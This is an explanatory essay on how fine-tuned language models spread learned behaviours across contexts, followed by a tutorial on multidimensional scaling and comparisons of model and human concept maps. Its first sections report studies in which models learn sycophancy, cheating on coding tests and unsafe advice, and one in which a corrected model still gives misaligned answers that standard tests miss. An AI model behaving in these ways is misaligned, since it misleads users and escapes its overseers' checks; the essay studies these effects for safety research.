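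Other settings, such as the learning rate, moved the models along the line but barely changed its slope. So gentler training reduces how far a behaviour spreads mainly because the model learns less of it.

Mukherjee and colleagues also taught models sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes. Models that learned it from legal questions were about as sycophantic on finance, security and sports questions, whichever layers the researchers had trained. The gradient is nearly flat, so it doesn't show whether the models still distinguished the subjects.

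Guttman and Kalish measured a generalization gradient by keeping the training the same and varying the test colour. Mukherjee and colleagues' line is not a gradient of this kind, because the test domain stays the same along it and the amount the model has learned varies. The equivalent with pigeons would be to train some birds briefly and others for weeks, then compare each bird's pecking at 550 and 600 nm. A consistent relation between the two rates would help to predict another bird's response to 600 nm from its response to 550 nm, but not its response to 650 nm.

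Even for a familiar pair of domains, the predictions are less accurate than you might expect from the 0.97. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests with unsafe answers, the line's predictions were worse than the fifth model's own average.

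The rates also depend on who decides what is unsafe. Mukherjee and colleagues applied two sets of criteria to the same 547,156 answers about medicine and DIY. One set classed 25.4 per cent of them as unsafe and the other only 4.3 per cent. The relation between domains stayed roughly linear with both, so its shape is more trustworthy than any particular rate. These measurements include the judge's concept of "unsafe" as well as the model's, whereas an experimenter counting a pigeon's pecks doesn't have to make such a judgement.

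### A goblin in every conversation

Language models can also learn a behaviour in one context and carry it into another. OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for using metaphors about creatures while it played a nerdy character. The chatbot then began to mention goblins in conversations where they were out of place. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* and try to explain why some behaviours spread and others don't.

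Researchers fine-tuned models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests. Every training example began with the same *system prompt*, an instruction that a developer puts before the user's question. To measure how specific a behaviour was to that prompt, they subtracted its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. A model that mentioned goblins in 60 per cent of answers under the training prompt and 10 per cent elsewhere would score 50 points.

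Zhao and colleagues think that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays unless told otherwise, and that this persona influences its behaviour in every context. If so, training in a context close to the default should affect behaviour in all contexts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each system prompt was to the default by running each model on 10,000 web texts with and without the prompt and comparing the average hidden states.

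Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviours learned under prompts further from the default spread less. The correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for models based on Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for those based on Llama-3.1-8B. This distance is measured from the training context to the default, whereas the horizontal axis of a gradient shows the distance from the training context to each test. It may therefore help predict how wide a gradient is, but not which other contexts the behaviour will reach.

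Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance between contexts. They first trained a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt, which moved that context close to the default. When they then taught it to cheat on coding tests under the playful prompt, the narrowness score was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, meaning that it cheated about as much under the other prompts. For goblins, the score fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

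This supports the idea that distance affects how far a behaviour spreads, but some of the effect may come from extra training of any kind. When the first stage instead aligned two unrelated prompts, the distance hardly changed, but the score for sycophancy fell from 26.0 to 16.9 and the score for cheating rose from 18.5 to 26.0. Zhao and colleagues warn that distance predicts only which of several training contexts will make a behaviour spread least, not how far it will spread.

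They also found a way to confine a behaviour to its training prompt. Qwen3-4B, trained to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", did so in 56 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39 per cent under others. When the training also included the model's original answers, without goblins, to questions that had no system prompt, the rate under other prompts fell to 4 per cent and the rate under the training prompt rose to 63 per cent.

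This is discrimination training, although Zhao and colleagues don't describe it that way. The helpful-assistant prompt is S+ and the absence of a prompt is S−, much as silence was S− for some of Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons.

Correcting a behaviour afterwards can also teach a model to discriminate, but not in the way the trainer wants. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a misaligned GPT-4.1 on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave no misaligned answers in the standard test, but still gave many when the prompt resembled its earlier training on code. The standard questions were too different from that training to reveal the remaining misalignment.

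### Good advice in the wrong place

A behaviour that is appropriate in one context can spread to another where it does harm. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on appropriate answers, such as advice to keep research data so that others can check the results. They then asked the models about situations where the same behaviour would be wrong, such as what an app should do with its users' private data.

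| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned answers before (%) | Misaligned answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4 | 29.2–51.1 |
| Keeping or sharing research data and code | Private data | 0.2–2.4 | 11.9–31.2 |
| Facts about risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8 | 17.0–31.4 |

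Each range covers the four models. Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples, so the figures show that the behaviour can spread but don't measure how often it does. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates but left them well above those before training, so the models were not just reacting to familiar words.

The behaviour spread much less widely than in emergent misalignment. On eight questions that researchers often use to detect it, none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2 per cent of the time. A developer who relied on those questions would have concluded that the training was harmless.

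Bakman and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the privacy problem. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably help. Adding just 50 good answers about private data returned the rate to its level before training. The general examples didn't contrast research data with private data, so the model could learn from them without learning to tell the two apart. The 50 examples worked like an S− close to S+. To confirm that the model had learned to discriminate, an experimenter would also check that it still told researchers to keep their data. The method is limited in practice because the trainer has to know where the behaviour will spread before choosing the examples.

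### Owls and acacias

In the studies so far, the training and test cases had something in common, even if only bad intent. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) linked unrelated behaviours in *Behavioral Couplings*. They invented three characters with two traits each and trained models on 1,000 documents about each character, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Another loves owls and acacia trees.

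Reading the documents had little effect on the models' answers. Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on only one of the two traits, with no mention of the character. A model that learned to explain science like a rubber duck also began telling users to let their friendships go. Across the three characters and two models, the second trait appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers to relevant questions. The same fine-tuning never produced the second trait in models that had not read the documents.

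Animal psychologists call a similar effect *sensory preconditioning*. If a dog repeatedly hears a bell while it sees a light, and then learns to lift its paw at the bell, it may also lift its paw at the light. The dog doesn't need to find the bell and the light similar, just as the model doesn't need to find owls similar to acacias. Blough pointed out that when pigeons respond equally to two stimuli, this doesn't prove that they find them similar.

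The links were fairly specific. Fine-tuning on a neighbouring trait, such as a love of cats or eagles instead of owls, brought out the second trait in no more than 10 per cent of answers. The result for the owl character is weaker evidence of specificity, because the instructions for writing its documents specified that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. The model may have learned the exception from the text.

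The links could also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a new character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 per cent of answers to relevant questions, although no document had mentioned ducks and whisky together. The fine-tuning examples were all cheerful explanations of science, so a developer would not find the cause by reading them.

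### Why a new pair is hard to predict

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how training one trait would affect others. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and risk-taking. For each trait, they fine-tuned three models on 50 example answers, then measured the other 23 traits. They compared several kinds of prediction with the actual changes using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the changes in the right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

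| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Asking the same model for the trait in a system prompt | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by another model, Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The effect in the opposite direction, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

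Hunter and colleagues conclude that no single predictor dominates. The best way to predict the spread was to run the experiment on another model and use that result as the prediction, much as one might predict a pigeon's gradient by testing a different pigeon. This method requires no understanding of why the behaviour spreads.

This is consistent with the straight lines that Mukherjee and colleagues found. Once someone has measured how unsafe medical advice spreads to DIY, α and β are known for that pair of domains, and further training mostly moves a model along the line. But the equation doesn't give their values for a new pair.

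A map of distances between domains could supply the missing numbers, as Shepard's rescaled wavelengths did for colours. But distance on an ordinary map is the same in both directions. If distance alone determined the spread, training a model to be spiteful would change its risk-taking about as much as training it to take risks would change its spitefulness. Hunter and colleagues found little of this symmetry when they fine-tuned models on examples to imitate (the correlation between the two directions was 0.18), and more when they rewarded answers that showed the trait (0.56). They ran each combination only once, so chance may have hidden some of the symmetry.

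Fine-tuning also changes a model in ways that have little to do with the trait being taught. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to refuse fewer harmful requests and show less concern for the user whichever trait it had learned. Hunter and colleagues call this *drift*, and found that it moved the model back towards its state before it was trained as an assistant. Drift explains why the average effect of other training runs predicts the effect of a particular run so well. An experimenter has to subtract it, like the floor of a pigeon's gradient, before treating the remainder as generalization. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, although the lowest-rated ones caused more.

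The names of two domains also aren't enough to predict whether a behaviour will spread from one to the other. "From code to everyday conversation" describes both the insecure code that made models broadly misaligned and the same code in a security course, which mostly didn't. A forecaster would also need to know which feature of the examples will control the behaviour, and what the model has previously read about that feature. After reading about Ducky, Hahm and colleagues' models didn't discourage friendships when simply asked about them, but they did in 45 per cent of answers when a system prompt requested the rubber-duck style. A forecaster could therefore have found the link before any fine-tuning, but only by trying that style and then asking about friendships.

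### Would people draw the same lines?

These experiments show which cases a model groups together when it learns a particular behaviour. They can show a mismatch between the model's concepts and people's only if we also know how people would group the same cases. Measuring this is more reliable than inferring it from the researchers' surprise at the results.

In emergent misalignment, the model's categories may resemble human ones. Most of us wouldn't trust medical advice from a programmer who secretly put security holes in a customer's software, but we would probably feel differently about a teacher who wrote the same code for a security course. The model may have learned the concept of a malicious person when its trainers meant to teach it something narrower. The privacy results look more like a mismatch between the model's categories and ours, since few people would conclude from advice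 about research data that an app should keep its users' secrets.

Hunter and colleagues come closest to a comparison with humans, using correlations between human traits. The most interesting difference between the models and humans concerns cooperation. Training the models to be cooperative made them less agreeable, less caring towards the user and more willing to help with harmful requests, whereas the human correlations predict the opposite. The models may have a different concept of cooperation, perhaps one closer to "do what others want". But drift pushes Qwen3.5-9B in the same direction, and the human figures are indirect, because Hunter and colleagues matched each trait to the closest one that psychologists study and had Claude supply the correlations.

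A direct comparison with people would be easy to run. Participants could read ten answers to medical questions from an unnamed adviser, some of them dangerous, and estimate how likely the same adviser is to give dangerous advice about cooking, home repairs or computer security. Marjieh and colleagues' question about the invented enzyme worked much the same way. Varying the number of dangerous answers would produce a line for people to compare with Mukherjee and colleagues' line.

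This would measure what people expect of someone else, whereas fine-tuning changes what the model itself does. For a fairer comparison, an experimenter could teach both people and models a harmless habit, such as always recommending the cheapest travel option, and test whether they carry it over to food or furniture. Even if the results matched, they would show only how far each topic is from travel. To find out whether food and furniture are also as far apart for people as for the model, the experimenter would have to compare every pair of topics.

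## How does multidimensional scaling turn judgments into a map?

Comparing every pair of topics gives a table of dissimilarities, like the chart of distances between cities in a road atlas. Mapmakers measure those distances on a map. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) does the reverse and makes a map from the table. The table grows quickly, because n cases make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten topics make 45 pairs, and the 26 letters of the alphabet make 325.

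### What goes into the table

Several kinds of response can fill the table:

| Response | Sign that two cases are similar |
|---|---|
| Similarity ratings | The subject gives the pair a high rating |
| Confusions | The subject often mistakes one for the other |
| Search times | The subject takes long to find one among copies of the other |
| Odd-one-out choices | The subject usually picks some third item as the odd one |

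Only the ratings require a subject that can answer questions about similarity. In an experiment Donald Blough reported in 1982, three pigeons learned to tell each letter of the alphabet from the others. They confused some pairs more often than others, and the errors gave a map that resembled the human one. Pigeons can't read, so the resemblance probably comes from the shapes of the letters.

Blough (1988), in *Quantitative relations between visual search speed and target-distractor similarity*, used search times instead. Three pigeons saw 32 small shapes on a screen, 31 of them identical, and had to peck at the odd one. Most of the experiments tested every possible pair from a set of shapes, with more than a thousand searches a session. For squares of six sizes, the average correlation between different birds' search times was 0.975. After Blough subtracted a fixed minimum time for each bird,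 the search times fell roughly exponentially with distance on the map, much as Shepard's law would suggest.

A table of similarity judgments depends on the subject making them as well as on the things being compared. Blough gives the example of spoken "L" and "R", which sound quite distinct to native English speakers and extremely similar to native Japanese speakers. So it makes sense to have people and a model judge the same things. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend asking the model for similarity ratings, which works even if the developer keeps the model's weights secret.

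### From distances to positions

Suppose the dissimilarity between A and B is 3, between B and C is 4, and between A and C is 7. The three cases fit on a line, because 3 + 4 = 7. If the dissimilarity between A and C is 5 instead, the three cases need a plane, where they form a right-angled triangle. If it is 8, no map in any number of dimensions can match all three dissimilarities, because the straight line from A to C would have to be longer than the path through B.

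A program needs a way to find the positions from the numbers. According to Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, the first fully workable method was Torgerson's, from 1952. It squares every dissimilarity and then computes, for each pair of cases i and j,

b(i, j) = −½ (d² − row mean − column mean + overall mean)

where d is their dissimilarity and the means are those of the squared table. If the cases lie on a line, b(i, j) is the position of i multiplied by the position of j, with both measured from the centre of the map. For the dissimilarities 3, 4 and 7, the results are:

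| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.11 | 1.11 | −12.22 |
| B | 1.11 | 0.11 | −1.22 |
| C | −12.22 | −1.22 | 13.44 |

The diagonal contains squared distances from the centre, so A, B and C are 3.33, 0.33 and 3.67 away from it. The negative numbers put C on the opposite side from A and B. The positions are therefore −3.33, −0.33 and 3.67, which give the correct distances of 3, 4 and 7.

With more dimensions, each entry is a sum of such products, one for each axis. Eigenvalue decomposition, a standard calculation, finds the axis along which the cases spread out most, then the axis at right angles to it with the next most spread, and so on. For distances of 3, 4 and 7, one axis accounts for all of the spread. For distances of 3, 4 and 5, the main axis accounts for 78 per cent and the second for 22 per cent, so an experimenter who keeps only the main axis gets a simpler map with some of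 the distances wrong.

### Keeping only the order

Torgerson's method relies on the numerical values of the responses. But someone who rates one pair of animals 8 for similarity and another pair 4 may not find the first pair twice as alike, and a search that takes twice as long doesn't show that two shapes are twice as similar. The order of the responses is easier to trust, so *nonmetric* scaling uses only the order. It assumes that a more dissimilar pair should be at least as far apart on the map as a less dissimilar one.

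Roger Shepard worked on this idea at Bell Laboratories, where his program first settled on a stable map on 17 March 1961. His colleague Joseph Kruskal then gave the method a precise goal. Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, defines a measure of how badly a map violates the order, and looks for the map that makes it as small as possible. The measure is called *stress*:

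stress = √[ Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² ]

Here d is the distance between two cases on the map, and d̂ is the nearest value that fits the order of the judgments. Suppose a subject finds a rat and a mouse most alike, a mouse and a cat less so, and a rat and a cat least alike. The program's first attempt puts these pairs 2, 5 and 4 units apart, so the last two are in the wrong order. The closest numbers that don't break that order are 2, 4.5 and 4.5. The squared errors are 0, 0.25 and 0.25, the squared distances add up to 45, and the stress is √(0.5/45), or about 0.11. The program moves the animals a little to reduce the stress, and repeats the process until the stress stops falling. Without the division by Σd², it could reduce the stress just by shrinking the map.

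The order of the pairs alone can fix the distances when there are many items. A flat map of 26 letters has only 52 coordinates, and they have to satisfy the order of 325 pairs, so each letter can move only a little without breaking that order. The order constrains a map of few items much less. Blough's one-dimensional map of the six squares had a stress of just 0.01, and Blough remarks that a good fit was to be expected with so little data.

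The experimenter also has to choose the number of dimensions. Adding a dimension never makes the best possible fit worse, so low stress alone can't justify an extra one. For example, a second dimension reduced the stress for the squares to 0.003, although they differed only in size. The line of squares had bent into a C, which Blough attributes to noise in the data. A sensible experimenter stops adding dimensions when another would barely reduce the stress, and checks whether the extra ones predict responses that the program didn't use.

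A map made from pigeons' search times doesn't always match the physical measurements of the shapes. For 16 rectangles of different heights and widths, height dominated the map, and width mattered more for the larger rectangles. For another set, in which each figure combined a U with a block, Blough reports that the map had two dimensions, which matched the width of the U and the size of the block. The program found these dimensions from the search times alone, without any description of the figures.

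### The case of the misplaced bat

Turning, flipping or sliding a map made by multidimensional scaling leaves all its distances the same, so two maps can look quite different and contain the same information. *Procrustes alignment* slides, turns, flips and usually rescales one map until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points on the other. The remaining gaps between matching points measure how much the maps differ. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method Cacioli used for numbers, correlates the two tables of dissimilarities directly, without making maps.

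In an invented example, people and a model judge four animals. They agree about the mouse, the rabbit and the robin, but people put the bat near the mouse, while the model puts it near the robin:

| Pair | Distance for people | Distance for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and rabbit | 3 | 3 |
| Mouse and robin | 4 | 4 |
| Rabbit and robin | 5 | 5 |
| Bat and mouse | 3 | 5 |
| Bat and rabbit | 6 | 4 |
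| Bat and robin | 5 | 3 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 0, although half of the distances are identical. Someone who saw only the correlation would think that the model's concept of animals had nothing in common with ours.

Procrustes alignment is even more misleading here. The best fit, without rescaling, flips one of the maps over and leaves gaps of 2.9 units for the mouse, 2.1 for the rabbit, 1.5 for the robin and only 0.7 for the bat. The method minimizes the total squared gap, so it moves the three animals that could match exactly out of line to shrink the gap for the bat. An experimenter who aligned the maps using only the mouse, rabbit and robin would find no gap for those three and a gap of 7.2 for the bat, which is larger than any distance in the table.

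The experimenter can find out which animals to exclude by repeating the RSA with a different animal removed each time. Without the bat, the correlation rises from 0 to 1. Without the mouse or the robin it stays at 0, and without the rabbit it falls to −1.

With more animals, the danger is instead that a good overall score can hide a serious error. A bat among a hundred animals is in only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2 per cent, so the model could misplace it completely and still get an excellent score. A tester would need to know if the misplaced case were a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but the overall score might not show it.

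A low correlation can also hide a shared set of dimensions. Take a hamster, a weasel, a cow and a bear, which differ in size and in whether they are tame or wild. Suppose that for people a difference in wildness adds 4 to the distance between two animals and a difference in size adds 1, while for the model it is the other way round:

| What differs | Pairs | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | Hamster and cow, weasel and bear | 1 | 4 |
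| Wildness only | Hamster and weasel, cow and bear | 4 | 1 |
| Both | Hamster and bear, weasel and cow | 5 | 5 |

The correlation is −0.04, yet the model makes the same two distinctions as people and differs only in how much weight it gives each one. Stretching the model's map fourfold in one direction and shrinking it fourfold in the other would make it match the people's map perfectly. Procrustes alignment can't do this, because it rescales every direction by the same factor. INDSCAL, a variant of MDS, allows for such differences by making one map for several subjects and giving each subject its own weight for each dimension.

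Different weights are still a mismatch. This model would treat a bear as more like a cow than like a weasel, which could matter a lot to someone deciding which animals to approach. But a trainer only has to change how much weight the model gives to wildness, not teach it to recognize wild animals.

### Does the map predict anything else?

A map could summarize one set of judgments well yet be unrelated to the subject's other behavior. To test this, an experimenter can use the map to predict the subject's responses in a different task. The usual tool is the *Generalized Context Model*, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s. According to *The generalized context model* (2012), it assumes that people represent a category such as "birds" by storing all the sparrows, robins and ostriches they have met, and that they classify a new animal by its similarity to these examples.

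For two categories, the probability that the subject puts a new case x in category A is

P(A) = Σ s(x, a) / [ Σ s(x, a) + Σ s(x, b) ]

where the sums run over the stored members a of category A and b of category B. The similarity s often follows Shepard's law, written here as exp(−cd).

Suppose the subjects in the bat example have learned that the mouse and the rabbit are mammals and that the robin is a bird. With c = 1, the bat's similarity for people is exp(−3) = 0.050 to the mouse, exp(−6) = 0.002 to the rabbit and exp(−5) = 0.007 to the robin. The probability that people call the bat a mammal is (0.050 + 0.002)/(0.050 + 0.002 + 0.007), or about 89 per cent. The same calculation for the model gives 33 per cent. If the model nevertheless calls the bat a mammal nearly every time, it isn't classifying animals by the distances on this map, perhaps because it learned from its training text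 that bats are mammals.

Nosofsky tested people in this way. In a reply from 1988, Nosofsky (1988) recalls making a map from people's mistakes in identifying individual stimuli, then using it to predict how people would sort the same stimuli in four separate categorization tasks. The map needed one adjustment, because people attend to different things in different tasks. The model therefore gives each dimension its own weight:

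d = Σ wₖ |xₖ − yₖ|

Here xₖ and yₖ are the positions of the two cases on dimension k, and wₖ is the share of attention that the dimension gets. This version adds up the differences along each dimension, while others use the straight-line distance. Someone choosing cages for the hamster, weasel, cow and bear would give most of the weight to size, and someone deciding which to stroke would give most of it to wildness.

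*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* points out that when this formula is combined with the exponential, adding distances amounts to multiplying similarities. Two cases are therefore very similar only if they are similar on every dimension that gets attention. For example, a similarity of 0.9 in size and 0.1 in wildness gives an overall similarity of 0.09.

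The weights also make the test easier to pass, because adjusting them afterwards gives an experimenter a better chance of fitting almost any result. The test is still demanding if the map is fixed in advance and has few dimensions. With two dimensions, only one weight is free to vary, because the two must add up to 1, and that weight has to account for how the subject sorts every case.

### Is similarity a distance?

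Amos Tversky thought that psychologists had taken the idea of a map too literally. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, lists three rules that all distances obey and argues that similarity can break them:

- Nothing is closer to a thing than the thing itself. Yet in some experiments people identify an object as a different object more often than as itself.
- The distance from A to B is the same as from B to A. Yet people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea.
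- The direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. Yet Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, while Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

Tversky considers the second failure the clearest. He concedes that examples like the one about Jamaica don't necessarily refute the rule about routes. Rough judgments can't show that one dissimilarity is larger than the sum of two others.

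His alternative, the *contrast model*, replaces positions on a map with lists of features:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The similarity of a to b increases with the features they share (A ∩ B) and decreases with those that only a has (A − B) and those that only b has (B − A). The function f measures how prominent the features are, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose that a person associates four features with both North Korea and China, two with North Korea alone and ten with China alone, all equally prominent. If the person attends more to a than to b, α might be 0.5 and β 0.1, with θ equal to 1. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and that of China to North Korea is 4 − 5 − 0.2 = −1.2. Scores can be negative because only their order matters.

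Defenders of maps can explain some of these results by a change in attention. Nosofsky and Johansen treat similarity as depending on context, because attention to particular dimensions changes the distances. People comparing Jamaica with Cuba think of geography, while people comparing Cuba with Russia think of politics. Each comparison then uses a differently stretched map, and the distances on any one map can still obey all three rules.

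Asymmetries may also come from a preference for certain responses. In another experiment with letters, Blough found that pigeons did distinctly better with some pairs when one particular letter was the target, and he suggests that they may have had a preference or bias. Suppose a subject mistakes Q for O four times as often as O for Q. The two letters could still be equally similar in both directions if the subject is more inclined to answer "O". It should then also answer "O" too often when it sees C, D or G. If the asymmetry appears only with Q, a general preference for "O" can't explain it.

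Averaging the two directions before making a map, as Blough did with the search times, can hide asymmetries. This is reasonable when the differences are small, but the experimenter should check the original table first. Asymmetry matters for AI models too, as Ku and colleagues note, because they represent information as lists of numbers. The distance between two hidden states is the same in both directions, but a model's answers can depend on the direction of the question. A fair comparison therefore requires asking both people and the model how similar a fib is to a fraud, and how similar a fraud is to a fib.

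### Dimensions that can be absent

A more recent method combines maps with lists of features. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, collected 1,450,119 odd-one-out choices among photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The choices covered about one in 730 of the more than a billion possible triplets, so the researchers had to infer most of the table instead of filling it in pair by pair.

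The third object in a triplet changes which properties people pay attention to. They may group a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but not if it is wine, which has more in common with milk than a tomato does. An object that appears in many triplets therefore gets compared on many of its properties.

Zheng and colleagues describe each object by a list of numbers that can't be negative. Each number says how strongly the object has some property, and zero means that it doesn't have it. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The probability that people keep objects i and j together and choose k as the odd one out is

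P = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [ exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ) ]

Suppose that a tomato scores 2 for "food" and 1 for "red", milk scores 2 and 0, and lipstick scores 0 and 1.5. The similarities are 4 for tomato and milk, 1.5 for tomato and lipstick, and 0 for milk and lipstick. The formula predicts that 91 per cent of people will choose the lipstick, 7 per cent the milk and 2 per cent the tomato.

The program is not given the properties in advance. It starts with random numbers in 90 dimensions and adjusts them to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, subject to a penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers. The penalty pushes each number towards zero unless that number helps to explain the choices, which is why the method is called *sparse*. After discarding the dimensions that had shrunk to almost nothing, Zheng and colleagues had 49 left, and a typical object had only 14 of them.

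This also makes the dimensions easier to interpret than the axes of an ordinary map, which an experimenter can rotate without changing the distances. Rotating these axes would generally produce negative numbers or replace zeros with other values. One of the 49 dimensions was high for animals, others for things made of metal or wood, and another for red things. The researchers named the dimensions themselves, but they checked the names against lists of properties that other people had given for the same objects.

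Part of Tversky's criticism doesn't apply to this method. Suppose Jamaica scores 1 for "Caribbean" and 0 for "communist", Cuba scores 1 for both, and Russia scores 0 and 1. Multiplying two countries' scores on each feature and adding the products gives Cuba a similarity of 1 to both Jamaica and Russia, but gives Jamaica and Russia a similarity of 0 to each other. The order of multiplication makes no difference, though, so North Korea would still have to be exactly as similar to China as China is to North Korea.

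On new triplets, the 49 dimensions predicted people's choices 63.7 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent, and because people disagree, no method could have done better than about 67.3 per cent. Zheng and colleagues also chose 48 objects from different categories and retrained the program without any triplet that included two of them. The predicted similarities between the 48 objects correlated at 0.90 with the similarities measured from people's choices. The dimensions were worse at predicting which members of a category people find typical. The median correlation over nine categories was 0.55, and the correlation for animals was −0.14.

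The result depends somewhat on the random starting numbers. In repeated runs, the program found between 47 and 50 dimensions, and on average about 39 of them had a close match in any other run. An experimenter can match dimensions between people and a model in the same way, to see which ones they share, even if they weight them differently, and which ones only one of them has. A dimension without a match should be checked against other runs, though, because about ten lacked a close match even between runs on the same data.

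Randomly chosen triplets seldom contain several objects of the same kind, so they provide little information about fine distinctions within a category. Zheng and colleagues suggest collecting more triplets to capture these distinctions. Someone studying a model's concept of a lie would need many triplets drawn only from fibs, frauds, exaggerations and honest mistakes, because comparing a fib with a tomato and a hammer would reveal almost nothing about that concept.

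## Where do the maps of model and human concepts differ?

Rocks are a good test of fine distinctions within a category. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 for each of 30 geological types. They asked several vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, to rate the similarity of every possible pair (64,620 in all) from 1 to 9. For CLIP and ResNet-50, which can't answer questions, they used the distances between the networks' hidden states. An earlier study had collected human ratings of the same photographs.

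Sanders and colleagues used nonmetric multidimensional scaling to make a map for each model, with eight dimensions because the existing human map had eight. They rotated each model's map to fit the human one, then correlated the rocks' positions in the two maps along each human dimension. The table shows five of the eight dimensions.

| Dimension | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5-VL | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
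|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Rough or smooth texture | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Red or green hue | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The models matched people closely on lightness and shininess, but most matched them poorly on hue. These models are all much less capable than those of late 2026, so the exact figures matter less than what they show about the method.

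### Was the colour missing?

The eight-dimensional map of GPT-4o's ratings lost information about hue, which made it look as if the ratings hardly depended on whether a rock was reddish or greenish. When Sanders and colleagues made a ten-dimensional map from the same ratings and rotated it onto the human one, the correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80, so the ratings must have contained that information. The correlations for lightness and shininess hardly changed.

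The change is too large to have arisen just because a map with more dimensions can fit anything more closely. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in hue, and one of 0.80 accounts for 64 per cent. With 360 rocks, two extra dimensions of random numbers would typically add only about half a percentage point.

GPT-4o therefore did distinguish rocks by hue, but hue probably influenced its ratings less than it influenced people's. The mismatch is in the weight given to hue, as with tame and wild animals, and is not a missing distinction. An experimenter should call a dimension missing only if it stays missing when the map gets more dimensions. Sanders and colleagues report a ten-dimensional map only for GPT-4o, so the near-zero correlations for CLIP and ResNet-50 may also come partly from limiting their maps to eight dimensions.

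### Better than the human map

Sanders and colleagues also tested whether the maps could predict people's behaviour in another earlier experiment, in which people had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten types. They put each map into the Generalized Context Model, which predicts how people classify a case from its similarity to remembered examples, and compared the predictions with how people had classified the rocks.

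| Source of the map | Variation explained, map alone (%) | With five more features and adjustable attention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| People | 83.5 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 75.7 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.4 | 89.4 |
| CLIP | 72.9 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o's map predicted people's choices better than the map made from people's own ratings. The human map is very noisy because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, and Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's ratings capture the same structure with less noise. The advantage almost disappeared once they added five more features of the rocks and let the attention to each dimension vary.

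Qwen2.5-VL matched the human dimensions best on average and was by far the best on hue, yet its map predicted people's choices worse than the human map did. GPT-4o's map matched poorly on hue but predicted those choices best. The gap in hue evidently mattered little for sorting these rocks. It might matter a lot for sorting tomatoes by ripeness, so the importance of a difference between two maps depends on the task.

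### Octaves from text

Models can produce humanlike maps of things they have never seen or heard. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) used text to describe tones, colours, tastes and other stimuli to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They described a tone by its frequency, for example, and a colour by its web colour code. The models rated how similar the stimuli in each pair were, and the researchers compared these ratings with people's ratings of the same pairs.

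| Stimuli | Highest correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colours | 0.84 |
| Consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre (the character of a sound) | 0.42 |

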